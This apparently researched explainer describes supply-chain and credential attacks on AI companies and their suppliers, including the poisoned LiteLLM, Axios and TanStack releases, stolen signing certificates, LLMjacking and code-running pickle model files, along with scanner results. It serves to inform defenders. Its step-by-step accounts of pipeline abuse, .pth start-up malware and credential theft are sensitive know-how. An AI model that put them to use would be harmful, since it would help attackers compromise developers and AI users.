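# Supply-chain attacks and social engineering against AI companies, their suppliers and their customers

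## Whom does an AI company depend on, and what do attackers want from them?

A supply-chain attack reaches its target through a supplier, component or service that the target trusts. Social engineering means getting access by deceiving a person instead of defeating a technical barrier. AI companies face both, and attackers have many places to start because these companies build their products from other people's code and run them largely on other people's computers. A supplier can be a cloud company with thousands of staff or a volunteer who maintains free software. Many suppliers hold some of the AI company's code or data, or a credential (a secret that grants access, such as a password).

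NCSC NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), joint guidance from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies of seven other countries, divides the AI supply chain into five parts: data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. Many AI companies name some of their suppliers in published lists of "sub-processors", the outside firms that handle customer data for them. The programmer Willison (2025), in *Cursor*, recommends these lists for seeing how a service works internally, and used one to confirm that Anthropic's search features relied on the search engine Brave. Attackers can read the lists too, though the lists leave out open-source code and any contractor who never handles customer data.

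### Packages, build pipelines and signatures

A package is a bundle of reusable code that developers install from a public registry, such as PyPI for the language Python or npm for JavaScript. For example, someone building a shop's website can install a package such as Axios to fetch delivery times from a courier, instead of writing that code themselves. Packages rely on further packages, so a single installation can bring in dozens that the developer never chose. The people who maintain a package usually hold no customer data, but they have permission to publish its next version, which many machines will install without anyone looking at it. Attackers planted credential-stealing code in LiteLLM, a package that connects applications to AI services. Developers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day, according to figures from the security firm Snyk reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion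 AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026).

A build pipeline, or CI/CD system, automatically tests, assembles and publishes software. A pipeline probably produces each update to a banking app, for example. After a developer saves a change, the pipeline fetches the packages the app needs, runs the tests, assembles the app and sends it to the app store. To do this unattended, the pipeline needs its own credentials. A poisoned package that runs inside the pipeline may be able to steal these credentials, which are among the company's most valuable secrets.

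One of those secrets is the material for code signing, which adds a cryptographic mark to software to show who published it and that nobody has altered it since. The publisher makes the mark with a secret key, and a certificate ties that key to the publisher's name. Any computer can check the mark, but only the holder of the secret key can make it. When a Mac owner downloads the ChatGPT app and double-clicks it, macOS checks the signature before opening the app. It also checks whether Apple has notarized the app, meaning that Apple has run an automated check on it.

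A signature proves where software came from but not that it is harmless, and it gives no protection if the receiving program doesn't check it. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, states on its page *安全性* ("Security") that the editor does not verify the signatures of extensions, the add-ons that users download from its marketplace. Microsoft's VS Code, the editor Cursor is based on, does verify them.

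### Cloud hosts, login services and analytics firms

OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* of July 9, 2026, names 19 outside companies. Six of them, including Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave, supply the cloud infrastructure that processes customers' data. Snowflake provides the data warehouse, a central store for analysis. Okta handles user logins through its Auth0 service, so it helps decide whom OpenAI's systems accept as a genuine user. Five companies do customer support, and two of those, TaskUs and Accenture, also moderate content. For that work OpenAI may share samples of material its models have flagged, so the contractors' staff can see some of what customers wrote. Anthropic also uses several cloud providers to process customer data.

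Analytics firms, which measure how people use a website, tend to hold less. An attacker exported a dataset from Mixpanel, which measured use of OpenAI's developer site. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the dataset contained names, email addresses, rough locations, browser details and account identifiers, but no chats, passwords or payment details. OpenAI still warned customers to expect phishing, in which messages appear to come from a trusted sender and try to obtain a password or a click. A fake security alert is more believable if it includes the reader's correct account identifier.

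Many of these services connect to one another through access tokens, which are credentials that let one application act in another on a user's behalf, often under a standard called OAuth. *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (Opet, 2025), by JPMorganChase's security chief, gives the example of an AI service that connects to a company's email to tidy up people's calendars. After an employee clicks "allow" once, the service can read what it needs without asking for the password again. A thief who copies the token from the calendar service can read the same things.

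Opet argues that such connections merge the check on who is asking with the check on what that person may do, which companies used to keep separate. The bank is a large customer that wants better terms from its suppliers, and the letter's only evidence for this point is a general reference to "a number of incidents" at those suppliers over three years. But the mechanism is real, and it recurs in the AI cases of 2025 and 2026.

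### Data contractors and outside testers

AI companies buy much of their specialist training data. Mercor, a startup valued at $10 billion, recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to help produce it, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Such a firm holds its recruits' personal details and its clients' assignments. The assignments can be more sensitive than they look, because they show what a client is trying to teach its next model.

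Mercor confirmed in April 2026 that it was among the victims of the LiteLLM attack. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records, and published samples that appeared to include Slack data and internal tickets. Mercor did not answer Nolan's questions about those claims, and reports that the stolen data included clients' datasets were unconfirmed at the time.

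Outside testers look for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards in a model, sometimes before its release. They may need accounts on systems that the public cannot reach, and their notes can list ways to make the model misbehave.

### Inference providers, resellers and customers

An inference provider runs AI models for other companies. Each customer has an API key, a secret string that gives its programs access to the service and identifies the account to bill. For example, if a dental practice puts a chatbot on its website, the website's server sends the practice's key with every patient's question, and the provider bills the practice each month. Anyone who copies the key can send their own questions at the practice's expense.

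Cursor's security page shows how many such companies a single product can depend on. It lists which suppliers "see" customers' code and which "store" it. Amazon's cloud does both. Fireworks, Baseten and Together, three inference providers that run Cursor's own models, see code and may also briefly keep inputs and outputs from users who have agreed to share data. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI see code too. Another supplier, Turbopuffer, stores embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent passages of code so that a computer can search them by meaning. Cursor concedes that an intruder in that database could still learn something about the code.

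Resellers add a link to the supply chain. Zed, another code editor maker, offers AI models that it does not run. According to its *Subprocessor List*, Zed passes prompts from users of these hosted models to one of its AI providers. A reseller therefore handles its customers' prompts and needs its own access to the providers' models, and a customer's text may reach a company with which the customer has no contract. Users who connect an outside coding agent through their own provider account deal with that provider directly.

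Business customers and their users are at the end of the supply chain. They hold API keys, access tokens and the documents their staff paste into chats. They also install the AI companies' apps and extensions, and a coding agent (an AI system that reads and writes code and runs commands) may have free access to a developer's machine.

### What attackers take

Attackers usually target credentials first, because credentials give them access to everything else. Google's threat researchers and its incident-response firm, Mandiant, investigated a series of thefts of AI access in 2026 and found that the groups responsible mainly wanted tokens and other credentials (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

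Some of these thieves want only access to the models, which they can resell because large models are expensive to run. LLMjacking is the use of stolen keys or cloud accounts to run AI models at the victim's expense. Mandiant saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day, and cumulative charges of up to $1 million at some organizations. These figures come from victims who called in a specialist firm, so they are probably not a good guide to the typical case.

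Attackers want signing certificates because malware that carries a known company's signature looks like that company's product. OpenAI had to replace such certificates twice in the spring of 2026. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) describes the second case, in which a poisoned package ran on two employees' devices and took credentials from code repositories that also contained the signing certificates for the company's iOS, macOS and Windows products. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates, but it replaced them anyway, and every user of its Mac apps had to update.

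Customer data and chat records attract attackers because AI systems gather so much in one place. NCSC NZ makes this point about data that companies keep for training or as context for a model's answers. A chat transcript can contain anything a user chose to paste, from a draft contract to a password. According to *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026), the intruders at Fireworks reached chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of the workspaces of Notion, which makes note-taking and project software, and most of those could not be linked to a customer.

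Training data and model weights are the most expensive things on the list to produce. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a complete copy can run the model without its owner. The known losses at suppliers are smaller. 杨's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026) reports that the Fireworks intruders reached fragments of datasets and unfinished weights belonging to a small number of customers. In July 2026, an intruder reached some internal datasets and several service credentials at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models.

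### Three routes in

An attacker can tamper with a component that the target will willingly install. The attacker can also deceive a person, such as an employee who types a password into a fake login page or a help-desk worker who resets an account for the wrong caller. The remaining route is a bug or configuration error that leaves something open that should be closed.

Tampering seems to be most common in developers' everyday tools and package registries. In *AI supply chain risk is showing up in developer workflows first* (Zorz, 2026), Jaushin Lee, chief executive of the security company Zentera, says that most active incidents hit these targets, while manipulated model weights are still mainly seen in research demonstrations. Lee sells network protection and is giving an impression rather than a count, but the account fits the OpenAI and Mercor cases, which both began with packages.

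Real incidents rarely involve only one route of attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Extension Flaw Exposes Developer API Keys* (2026) describes a finding by the security firm LayerX that any extension installed in Cursor could read the API keys and session tokens the editor stored on the machine. To exploit this bug, an attacker must first get a malicious extension onto the machine, by tampering or deceit. Cursor reportedly responded that users were responsible for setting boundaries for extensions, and the flaw was still unfixed on April 28, 2026.

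OpenAI's first certificate replacement resulted from a compromise of the npm package Axios. The Hacker News (2026) reported that attackers took over an Axios maintainer's npm account and published two malicious versions of the package, and that Google attributes the attack to a North Korean group. On March 31, 2026, the OpenAI pipeline that signs its Mac apps downloaded and ran one of those versions.

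OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) identifies the company's own pipeline settings as the root cause. The pipeline referred to a component by a floating tag, a label that can later point to different code, instead of the fingerprint of one exact version. It also had no waiting period to keep out new package versions until they had been public for a set time. With stricter settings, the hijacked account alone would not have brought the attackers so close to the certificate. OpenAI concluded that the certificate had probably not left the pipeline, partly because of the order in which the steps happened to run, but treated it as stolen anyway.

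Criminal groups combine supply-chain attacks and social engineering by dividing the work. TeamPCP, the group linked to the LiteLLM attack, specializes in tampered packages, and Lapsus$ is known for phishing. Researchers at the security firm Wiz believe the two have begun to cooperate. Statistics that assign each incident a single cause therefore depend a good deal on which step of the attack the person counting recorded.

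### Two directions of spread

The Axios and Mixpanel incidents began at a supplier and affected an AI company. An attack on an AI company can also affect the people who use its products. For example, a thief with OpenAI's certificate could have tried to pass off malware as ChatGPT to Mac owners.

An outward attack reached Cursor's users on October 29, 2026, when an attacker placed altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on the servers behind Cursor's marketplace. Cursor estimates that up to 5,000 people may have received them (Rojas, 2026, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*). The attack did not affect Anthropic's own extension or systems.

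The same company can be both a customer and a supplier. Cursor buys from inference providers and supplies developers, and the October attack passed through it from the provider side to the developer side. Cursor had given Fireworks a read-only key to a single shared storage area. An attacker obtained the key and found further credentials in the stored records, one of which gave a way into the marketplace. Cursor had limited what the key could do, but it couldn't control how well Fireworks protected the key, and it had overlooked the credentials in the storage area.

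Monitoring may not help much once a supplier's credential is stolen, because a valid credential gives little indication of whether the supplier or a thief is using it. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), Uber, which also traces an intrusion to Fireworks, reported that the attacker used the supplier's genuine credentials and that Uber's alerts never fired. A credential's safety depends on the supplier's security, which depends in part on the supplier's own suppliers, including companies the customer may never have heard of. The second of the two Fireworks intrusions came through a cloud company that hosted Fireworks's development machines.

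## How does malicious code get into the software that AI companies build with?

Most malicious packages on PyPI are new ones. An attacker uploads a package with a name similar to a popular one, or shares a link to it, and hopes somebody installs it. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes attacks that instead insert malware into genuine packages that many people already use. Some attackers exploit weaknesses in a project's release process. Others steal publishing credentials from developers who installed a compromised package, then use them to compromise more packages, which they can keep doing as long as they obtain new credentials.

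In December 2022, an attacker uploaded malware to PyPI under the name of a component that PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, needed for its nightly test builds. In 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM twice, and OpenAI ran malicious versions of Axios and of packages from TanStack, a family of free tools for building web applications. The attackers used a different method each time to publish under a trusted name.

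### LiteLLM, March 2026: the security scanner

The March attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that searches software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run Trivy automatically in their build pipelines, so a malicious copy can reach the credentials in all those pipelines.

In late February, attackers stole a privileged access token from Trivy's pipeline on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. Akamai (2026) traces the theft to a misconfigured GitHub setting called pull_request_target, which can let a stranger's proposed change start a job that has access to the project's secrets. Trivy's team disclosed the theft on March 1 and replaced its credentials over a few days, but it did not revoke all the old ones at the same time. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, an attacker who still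 held a working token could have used it to read the new secrets as the team created them.

Many projects run Trivy through a GitHub component named trivy-action and select its version with a movable tag such as "0.34.2". On March 19, the attackers used their remaining access to point 76 of the component's 77 tags to malicious code. A pipeline set to use version 0.34.2 would then run malware, even if the company had not changed its settings in months.

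Aqua Security's *Update* (2026) explains that the attackers hid the change by copying the author, date and description of each original version onto the forged one. The malicious code ran first and then started the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected. The forgeries had code dated 2021 built on top of code from March 2026, which is impossible, but few people would think to look for that.

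Aqua Security reports that it contained the attack after about three hours, but its own list of dangerous periods for trivy-action extends to 05:40 UTC the next morning, nearly twelve hours after the attack began. Anyone who ran trivy-action during that time should assume that the attackers have their secrets. The attackers returned on March 22, when they published two more malicious versions of Trivy and made some of Aqua's internal code public.

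LiteLLM's pipeline ran the Trivy scanner as a routine check, and malware inside Trivy stole the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) names three weaknesses behind the theft. LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to one exact version. All the steps of the pipeline shared one environment, so the scanner had access to the publishing credentials even though it had no need to publish anything. And those credentials were stored as fixed values that stayed valid until somebody changed them.

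On March 24 at 10:39 UTC, the attackers used the stolen credentials to upload LiteLLM version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI. They uploaded version 1.82.8 the same way thirteen minutes later. The project's public source code on GitHub never contained the malware, so a developer who read that code before installing the package would have found nothing wrong.

### Why the malware ran even when nobody used LiteLLM

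In version 1.82.7, the attackers hid their code in LiteLLM's proxy server, a central gateway through which a company's applications reach AI models. Developers who used LiteLLM in other ways never triggered it. Version 1.82.8 kept that code and added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, which reached many more machines.

Each time Python starts, it reads every file whose name ends in ".pth" in the folder where it keeps installed packages. These files normally list other places to look for packages, but Python also runs code it finds in them. Suppose a student installs a note-summarizing tool that depends on LiteLLM, and the next day runs a homework script that sorts a list of numbers. The script doesn't use LiteLLM, but Python still runs the malware in the .pth file before it reaches the script's first line.

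FutureSearch, the company that discovered the attack, states in *LiteLLM Hack* that installing version 1.82.8 was enough to run the malware. That is true in practice for most machines, but the malware probably runs when the next Python process starts, because the installer's own process is already running when the malicious file arrives. In a build pipeline, the next process may start only seconds later.

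Once running, the malware searched the machine for credentials. It copied the keys that developers use to log in to servers, along with access keys for Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud accounts, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the history of typed commands. It also copied environment variables, the settings that a computer passes to its programs, where developers often keep API keys. It encrypted everything so that only the attackers could read it, then sent it to an internet address that imitated one of LiteLLM's. Victims who had recorded the traffic could therefore see that data had been sent, but they couldn't tell what had been stolen.

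The malware also tried to spread through Kubernetes, a system many companies use to run their applications across a group of servers. If the malware was running in such a group, it read all the secrets stored there and tried to install a backdoor, a hidden way back in, on every server.

A programming mistake exposed the attack. The start-up file launched a second Python process to steal data. That process read the same start-up file and launched a third, and so on. An engineer at FutureSearch saw a laptop freeze under about 11,000 processes and forced it to restart.

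The engineer had not knowingly installed the new version of LiteLLM. According to FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026), the engineer's project was set to use an older, safe version. The malicious version was installed because the Cursor editor started a plugin that depended on LiteLLM, and the installer fetched the newest release, which the attackers had uploaded six minutes earlier. The engineer investigated with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which at first ruled out malware and attributed the excess processes to its own tools. At 11:40 UTC it found the start-up file. At 11:58 the engineer downloaded a fresh copy from PyPI in an isolated environment, confirmed that it still contained the malware, and reported the malware.

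The attackers tried to suppress news of the attack. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that hundreds of automated accounts flooded the public discussion on GitHub. Someone with control of the project owner's account then closed the discussion as "not planned".

### How long the March versions were online

Published figures differ on how long the malicious code could be downloaded. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's follow-up analysis gives 46 minutes, ending when PyPI quarantined the package and blocked further downloads at 11:25 UTC. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026) puts the quarantine at 13:38, which would make the exposure three hours.

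PyPI, which carried out the quarantine, says it came 2 hours and 32 minutes after the 10:39 upload, at about 13:11. PyPI received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, at 11:58, which matches the time FutureSearch's engineer emailed PyPI. The engineer had just downloaded a poisoned copy, which would have been impossible if PyPI had blocked the package at 11:25. The shorter figures are therefore wrong, including the one in FutureSearch's later article.

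The error could have led people who installed LiteLLM around noon to conclude that they were safe. But LiteLLM also told users in its notice to check anything they had installed before 16:00 UTC. By then, the company had worked with PyPI to delete both versions.

The download counts differ because they cover different periods. FutureSearch found 46,996 downloads of the two versions in PyPI's logs for the first 46 minutes, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the whole period. Neither number is a count of victims, because one build pipeline can download the same package many times a day, and version 1.82.7 did nothing on machines that never ran the proxy server.

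PyPI calculated that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest. FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend directly on LiteLLM would have accepted one of the poisoned releases. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made bundle of the program and everything it needs, was unaffected because its builders had fixed the versions of its components.

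### TeamPCP and the arrests

The Trivy malware contained a comment that named it "TeamPCP Cloud stealer". Aqua Security acknowledges that the label could have been planted to mislead. It still considers the attribution plausible because the malware used similar methods to TeamPCP's earlier tools and, like them, targeted cryptocurrency wallets.

The LiteLLM attack was part of a longer campaign, which Datadog Security Labs traces through Trivy, npm, Aqua's internal code and the security company Checkmarx before it reached PyPI. LiteLLM's poisoned versions hit companies including Mercor. On March 27 the attackers also poisoned Telnyx, a package for building phone services, and that malware stayed online for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

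Australian police, working with the FBI, arrested two suspected members of the hacking group TeamPCP on August 26. The men, aged 21 and 23, are from Western Australia and face 14 charges between them (Vicens, 2026, *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking*). The charges against the younger man include unauthorized modification of data and dealing with the proceeds of crime (Help Net Security, *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks*). Police allege that the two were "principal participants" in the group and that its malicious code may have compromised more than 1,000 organizations (iTnews, 2026, *Two Aussies alleged to be "principal participants" of TeamPCP hacking group*).

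Like the police, KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a news site that investigates cybercrime, had been tracking the 21-year-old. It had learned his real identity in June and had been in contact with him since.

### LiteLLM, October 2026: the key that nobody revoked

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after the March attack. It separated the stages of the pipeline so that a scanner could no longer access publishing credentials. It also began signing its Docker images and adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers system, which gives the pipeline a short-lived credential for each release so that it doesn't store a permanent one. These changes would probably have stopped the March attack, but in October the attacker used a different method.

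The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) recounts the attack, drawing on LiteLLM's own analysis. On May 27, somebody at LiteLLM added a configuration file to a public GitHub repository (a project's store of code). The file contained the master key to a LiteLLM Agent Platform, a tool the company uses to run coding agents. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys they needed to revoke, but they never revoked the master key.

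Overwriting a file that contains a key doesn't stop anyone who has already copied the key from using it, unless the key is changed. GitHub may also keep the overwritten version available to anyone who has the direct link to it.

On October 10, four and a half months later, an attacker used the key to enter the Agent Platform and found a GitHub access token there. LiteLLM's agents used the token to propose code changes, but it gave full control of every repository in LiteLLM's GitHub organization, because it belonged to the account that owned the organization and LiteLLM had not restricted it.

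That evening the attacker started two short jobs in LiteLLM's internal repositories. The jobs collected the GitHub tokens of two engineers who could approve releases, and sent the tokens to an outside address. The attacker deleted the records of both jobs within minutes and then apparently did little for eleven days.

Normally, an authorized engineer had to start each LiteLLM release, and a special account tied to a device in the company's office had to approve it. In the week of the attack, the company relaxed this rule because it wanted to publish updates more often. Any two engineers could then start and approve a release between them, and the attacker already held tokens from two engineers. The timing may be a coincidence, but an attacker with that much access could also have been waiting for such a change.

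On October 21 the attacker switched off protections on LiteLLM's code and changed the release pipeline to take source code from a lookalike repository, whose name differed only by a hyphen ("Berri-AI" instead of "BerriAI", the company behind LiteLLM). The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and the other to approve it. Version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC, and the matching Docker images followed at 11:46.

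The device in the office would have been a real obstacle because nobody can copy it over the internet. But an attacker with the owner's rights had already overridden other protections and might have gotten around this one too.

The unrestricted token gave the attacker both the engineers' tokens and the power to alter the pipeline, so most of the later barriers depended on that one token. They were therefore less independent than LiteLLM suggested in its first report, where it wrote that the attacker had to defeat several independent security controls. LiteLLM (2026) later marked parts of its early reports as inaccurate or incomplete, and wrote that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malware. In March, the missing release on GitHub had been a clue that something was wrong, but the October package came out of the official pipeline with the usual signature.

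Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the attack at 12:06 UTC, less than half an hour after the release. PyPI quarantined the package at 13:23, so it was online for about 1 hour and 45 minutes. Cleaning up the Docker images took until 14:20. The March attack had not affected people who used the official image, but this one exposed them, including those who had asked for the "latest" version. Customers on LiteLLM's private enterprise release were not affected.

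The cloud security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). The malware again ran whenever Python started and collected credentials. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon logins gave access to. As of October 26, no organization had publicly confirmed a breach through the release, and the attacker's identity was unknown.

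### Axios at OpenAI, March 2026: the company that installs the update

OpenAI encountered the same kind of attack as a user of the npm package Axios. (The package is unrelated to the news company Axios, which covered the story in *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026).) On March 31, attackers who had deceived an Axios maintainer and taken over their npm account published versions 1.14.1 and 0.30.4.

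Both malicious versions of Axios contained a new dependency called "plain-crypto-js", a name that could pass for an ordinary encryption tool. Anyone who installed either version also got this package, which The Hacker News reports installed a backdoor that worked on Windows, macOS and Linux. The versions were online for a few hours, according to SecurityWeek, and during that time the OpenAI pipeline that signs Mac apps downloaded and ran version 1.14.1.

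OpenAI blamed two settings in that pipeline, the floating tag and the lack of a waiting period. Trivy's users had relied on tags too. The safer choice is a commit hash, a long identifier that GitHub computes from the code and its history. Any change to the code produces a different hash, so requesting code by its hash always returns the same code.

With a waiting period of just one day, the pipeline would have skipped the malicious Axios version, because npm had removed it by then.

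The pipeline had access to the Mac signing certificate for ChatGPT, the Codex coding tools and the Atlas browser. OpenAI believes the malware "likely" failed to steal it, based on when the malware ran, when the pipeline supplied the certificate and the order of the other steps. Presumably the certificate wasn't available while the malware was looking for things to steal. An outside forensics firm helped investigate, but it's hard to prove that something on a short-lived machine was never copied.

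OpenAI replaced the certificate because keeping a copied one would do much more harm than replacing one that was still secret. Thieves with a copy could sign malware that a Mac would identify as OpenAI's, while an unnecessary replacement would only make Mac users install an update.

OpenAI did not revoke the old certificate immediately. Revocation makes Macs reject everything signed with a certificate, including genuine apps. If someone had downloaded ChatGPT in March but not yet opened it, macOS might have refused to launch it. OpenAI announced the problem on April 10 and set the revocation for May 8, which it described as a 30-day window.

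In the meantime, OpenAI worked with Apple to block new notarizations under the old certificate. A fake app signed with it would then lack Apple's approval, and macOS would refuse to open it unless the user deliberately overrode the warning. OpenAI also checked past notarizations, found no unexpected ones, and promised to revoke the certificate sooner if signs of misuse appeared. Delaying revocation left some risk for users who click through warnings, but it kept apps working for people who were slow to update.

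### TanStack, May 2026: the release pipeline itself

Three days after that deadline, on May 11, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in less than six minutes. TanStack had already adopted the protections that LiteLLM lacked in March. CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack* notes that every maintainer used two-factor login, which requires proof of identity besides a password, and that the project kept no permanent npm token to steal.

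npm instead used what it calls trusted publishing. When TanStack's release pipeline runs, GitHub issues it a short-lived token that confirms which project and pipeline it is, and npm accepts packages from whoever presents that token. The attackers needed to get their own code into the pipeline while it was running.

The attackers started with a pull request, a proposed change that anyone can submit to a public project. GitHub normally tests a stranger's pull request without giving it the project's privileges. TanStack had used pull_request_target, a setting that runs the automated job with more of those privileges and that had also exposed Trivy. The setting can be convenient for harmless chores such as labelling new proposals, but TanStack's job also downloaded and ran the stranger's code. On April 2, PyPI had advised Python projects to avoid the setting because it is so difficult to use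 safely.

The stranger's code altered the cache, a store of files that the pipeline saves to avoid downloading them again each time. Nobody needed to accept the pull request for this to happen. VPNCentral's *TanStack npm Packages Hit by Supply Chain Attack Targeting CI Credentials* reports that maintainers then merged unrelated, legitimate changes, which started the release pipeline, and the pipeline loaded the altered files from the cache. The malware then read the short-lived token from the running pipeline's memory and used it to publish packages.

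Security Boulevard's *The TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack That Hit 170 Packages* (2026) records the first batch of malicious packages at 19:20:39 UTC. TanStack's automatic tests had failed, so the pipeline skipped its own publishing step and, eight seconds after the packages appeared, marked the run as a failure. A maintainer who saw that result could reasonably have thought that nothing had been published. A second legitimate change, which a maintainer had merged at 19:16, had already triggered another run with the same altered cache, and the second batch appeared at 19:26:14.

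Each package also came with a valid provenance attestation, a signed record of which pipeline and source code produced it. According to CybelAngel, no one had documented this before for malicious npm packages. The attestation correctly showed that the packages came from TanStack's pipeline, but it could not show that someone else's code was running there. The attack depended on stealing a temporary token, so CybelAngel's statement that the attackers stole no credentials is true only of passwords and permanent tokens.

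An outside researcher noticed the attack on TanStack within 20 minutes, according to Reinhardt's *TanStack published its npm supply-chain postmortem*. The affected packages did not include TanStack Query, Table or Form, the project's best-known libraries. The attack was part of a wider one known as Mini Shai-Hulud, which hit more than 170 npm packages and two on PyPI, including the official package of the French AI company Mistral. TechRadar's *OpenAI confirms security breach in TanStack supply chain attack* attributes it to TeamPCP.

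At OpenAI, the malware ran on two employees' devices. It used their access to reach a limited number of internal code repositories and took what OpenAI describes as "limited credential material". OpenAI found no sign that the attackers took other code, reached customer data or used the credentials afterwards. It isolated the devices, ended the employees' login sessions, replaced every credential in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted the release of new code.

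Because those repositories also held signing certificates, OpenAI had to replace its Mac certificate again, weeks after the Axios attack. Mac users who had just updated their apps before the May 8 deadline had to update them again by June 12.

In response to the Axios incident, OpenAI was introducing waiting periods across the company in stages, but they had not yet reached these two devices. OpenAI says the new settings would have prevented the download, which is very plausible because a researcher identified the packages within 20 minutes. The two employees' devices could also reach repositories containing signing certificates, which is more worrying because waiting periods would not have changed that access.

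### What the four cases share

The attackers always published under a real project's name, with credentials that the registry accepted, so checking the spelling of a package's name or installing only well-known packages would not have protected anyone. Better credentials changed the attackers' methods but did not stop the attacks. In March, attackers stole LiteLLM's permanent token, which they could take away and use whenever they liked. TanStack's token expired quickly, so the attackers used it on the spot. In October, LiteLLM's attacker got the project's official pipeline to publish the package.

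Code also ran in environments with credentials it didn't need. LiteLLM's scanner had access to the publishing credentials, LiteLLM's coding agents held the organization owner's token, and OpenAI's signing pipeline downloaded brand-new packages from the internet. If LiteLLM had run Trivy in a separate environment in March, the malware would still have run but would not have found LiteLLM's publishing credentials.

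Several of these attacks followed an incomplete response to an earlier warning. An attacker needs only one credential or device that the clean-up missed. Trivy's team replaced its credentials on March 1 but left the attackers a way back in, which led to LiteLLM's first compromise. In May, LiteLLM removed its master key from view but did not revoke it. OpenAI chose the right remedy after the Axios attack but had not yet installed it everywhere when the TanStack attack happened.

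Automatic installers can install malware before anyone reports it, even when the report comes quickly. Outsiders raised the alarm after 79 and 27 minutes in the two LiteLLM cases and after about 20 minutes at TanStack. In the October and TanStack attacks, they caught the malware without a blunder like the endless processes that exposed it in March. But in the March attack, Cursor's plugin had put the poisoned LiteLLM on the engineer's laptop an hour before anyone reported it to PyPI.

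## Can downloaded models, add-ons and AI-suggested packages carry an attack?

The attacks on LiteLLM, Axios and TanStack could have hit any company that builds with open-source code. People who work with AI also download trained models, install add-ons that let an assistant use their email or files, and run installation commands that a language model wrote. Attackers have used all of these. There is much less evidence of harm from packages whose names language models invented than from malicious models and add-ons.

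### Model files that run code

To share a trained model, a developer saves its weights, the numbers it learned, to a file that others can download and load into memory. Python's built-in format for this, pickle, stores a list of instructions for rebuilding the model. These instructions can run almost any function that Python can reach on the computer, with inputs chosen by the file's author. Harmless files use this ability to create the layers of a neural network and fill them with numbers, but an attacker can use it to run a system command.

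Suppose a birdwatcher downloads a model that identifies birdsong. If the file is a malicious pickle, the attacker's command runs while the model loads, before the birdwatcher plays it any recordings. The model may then work normally.

Two newer formats, Safetensors and GGUF, hold only numbers and descriptions of those numbers in a fixed layout. Neither has an instruction for calling a function, so an attacker has nothing to run.

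Pickle files are still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 9.3% of them, including some from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM. According to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), monthly downloads from repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. But many repositories keep an old pickle copy beside a Safetensors version. *PickleBall* (2025) attributes 1.7 billion monthly downloads to repositories that offer both, so many of those users may never have opened a pickle file.

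PyTorch now reduces the risk by allowing a pickle file to use only functions on an approved list, unless the user turns this restriction off. But some harmless models need functions that are not on such lists. Qin and colleagues report that PickleBall, a research tool that works in a similar way, refused to load 51 of 252 harmless models.

### What the scanners catch and miss

Hugging Face also scans uploads. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) lists three scanners made for models (JFrog, Guardian and PickleScan) and two for malware in general (ClamAV and VirusTotal).

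Model scanners mostly look for the names of risky functions, which leads to false alarms. Hugging Face had marked 21 files in Qin and colleagues' sample as "unsafe", but the researchers inspected them all and found them harmless. Most were image-recognition models that used getattr, a routine Python function that attackers also find useful. Another 685 pickle files had no scan result.

Qin and colleagues then tested several scanners on 1,051 files, 92 of them malicious. PickleScan wrongly flagged 28.7% of the harmless files it could read. It caught every malicious file it could read, but it couldn't read seven others, which were packaged in a way that PyTorch and similar software can still load. ModelScan wrongly flagged only 4.9%, but it passed seven malicious files as safe and couldn't read a fifth of the collection.

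The researchers' own scanner, DITTO, works out what a file would do without running it, then asks a language model whether that looks like normal loading. It caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. With a different language model, GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 of the malicious files. Those 24 were demonstrations that did no real damage, such as printing a message, but the result shows that DITTO's detection rate depends on the choice of model. The same team built the scanner and the test collection, so DITTO may do less well on other files.

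### Malicious models on Hugging Face

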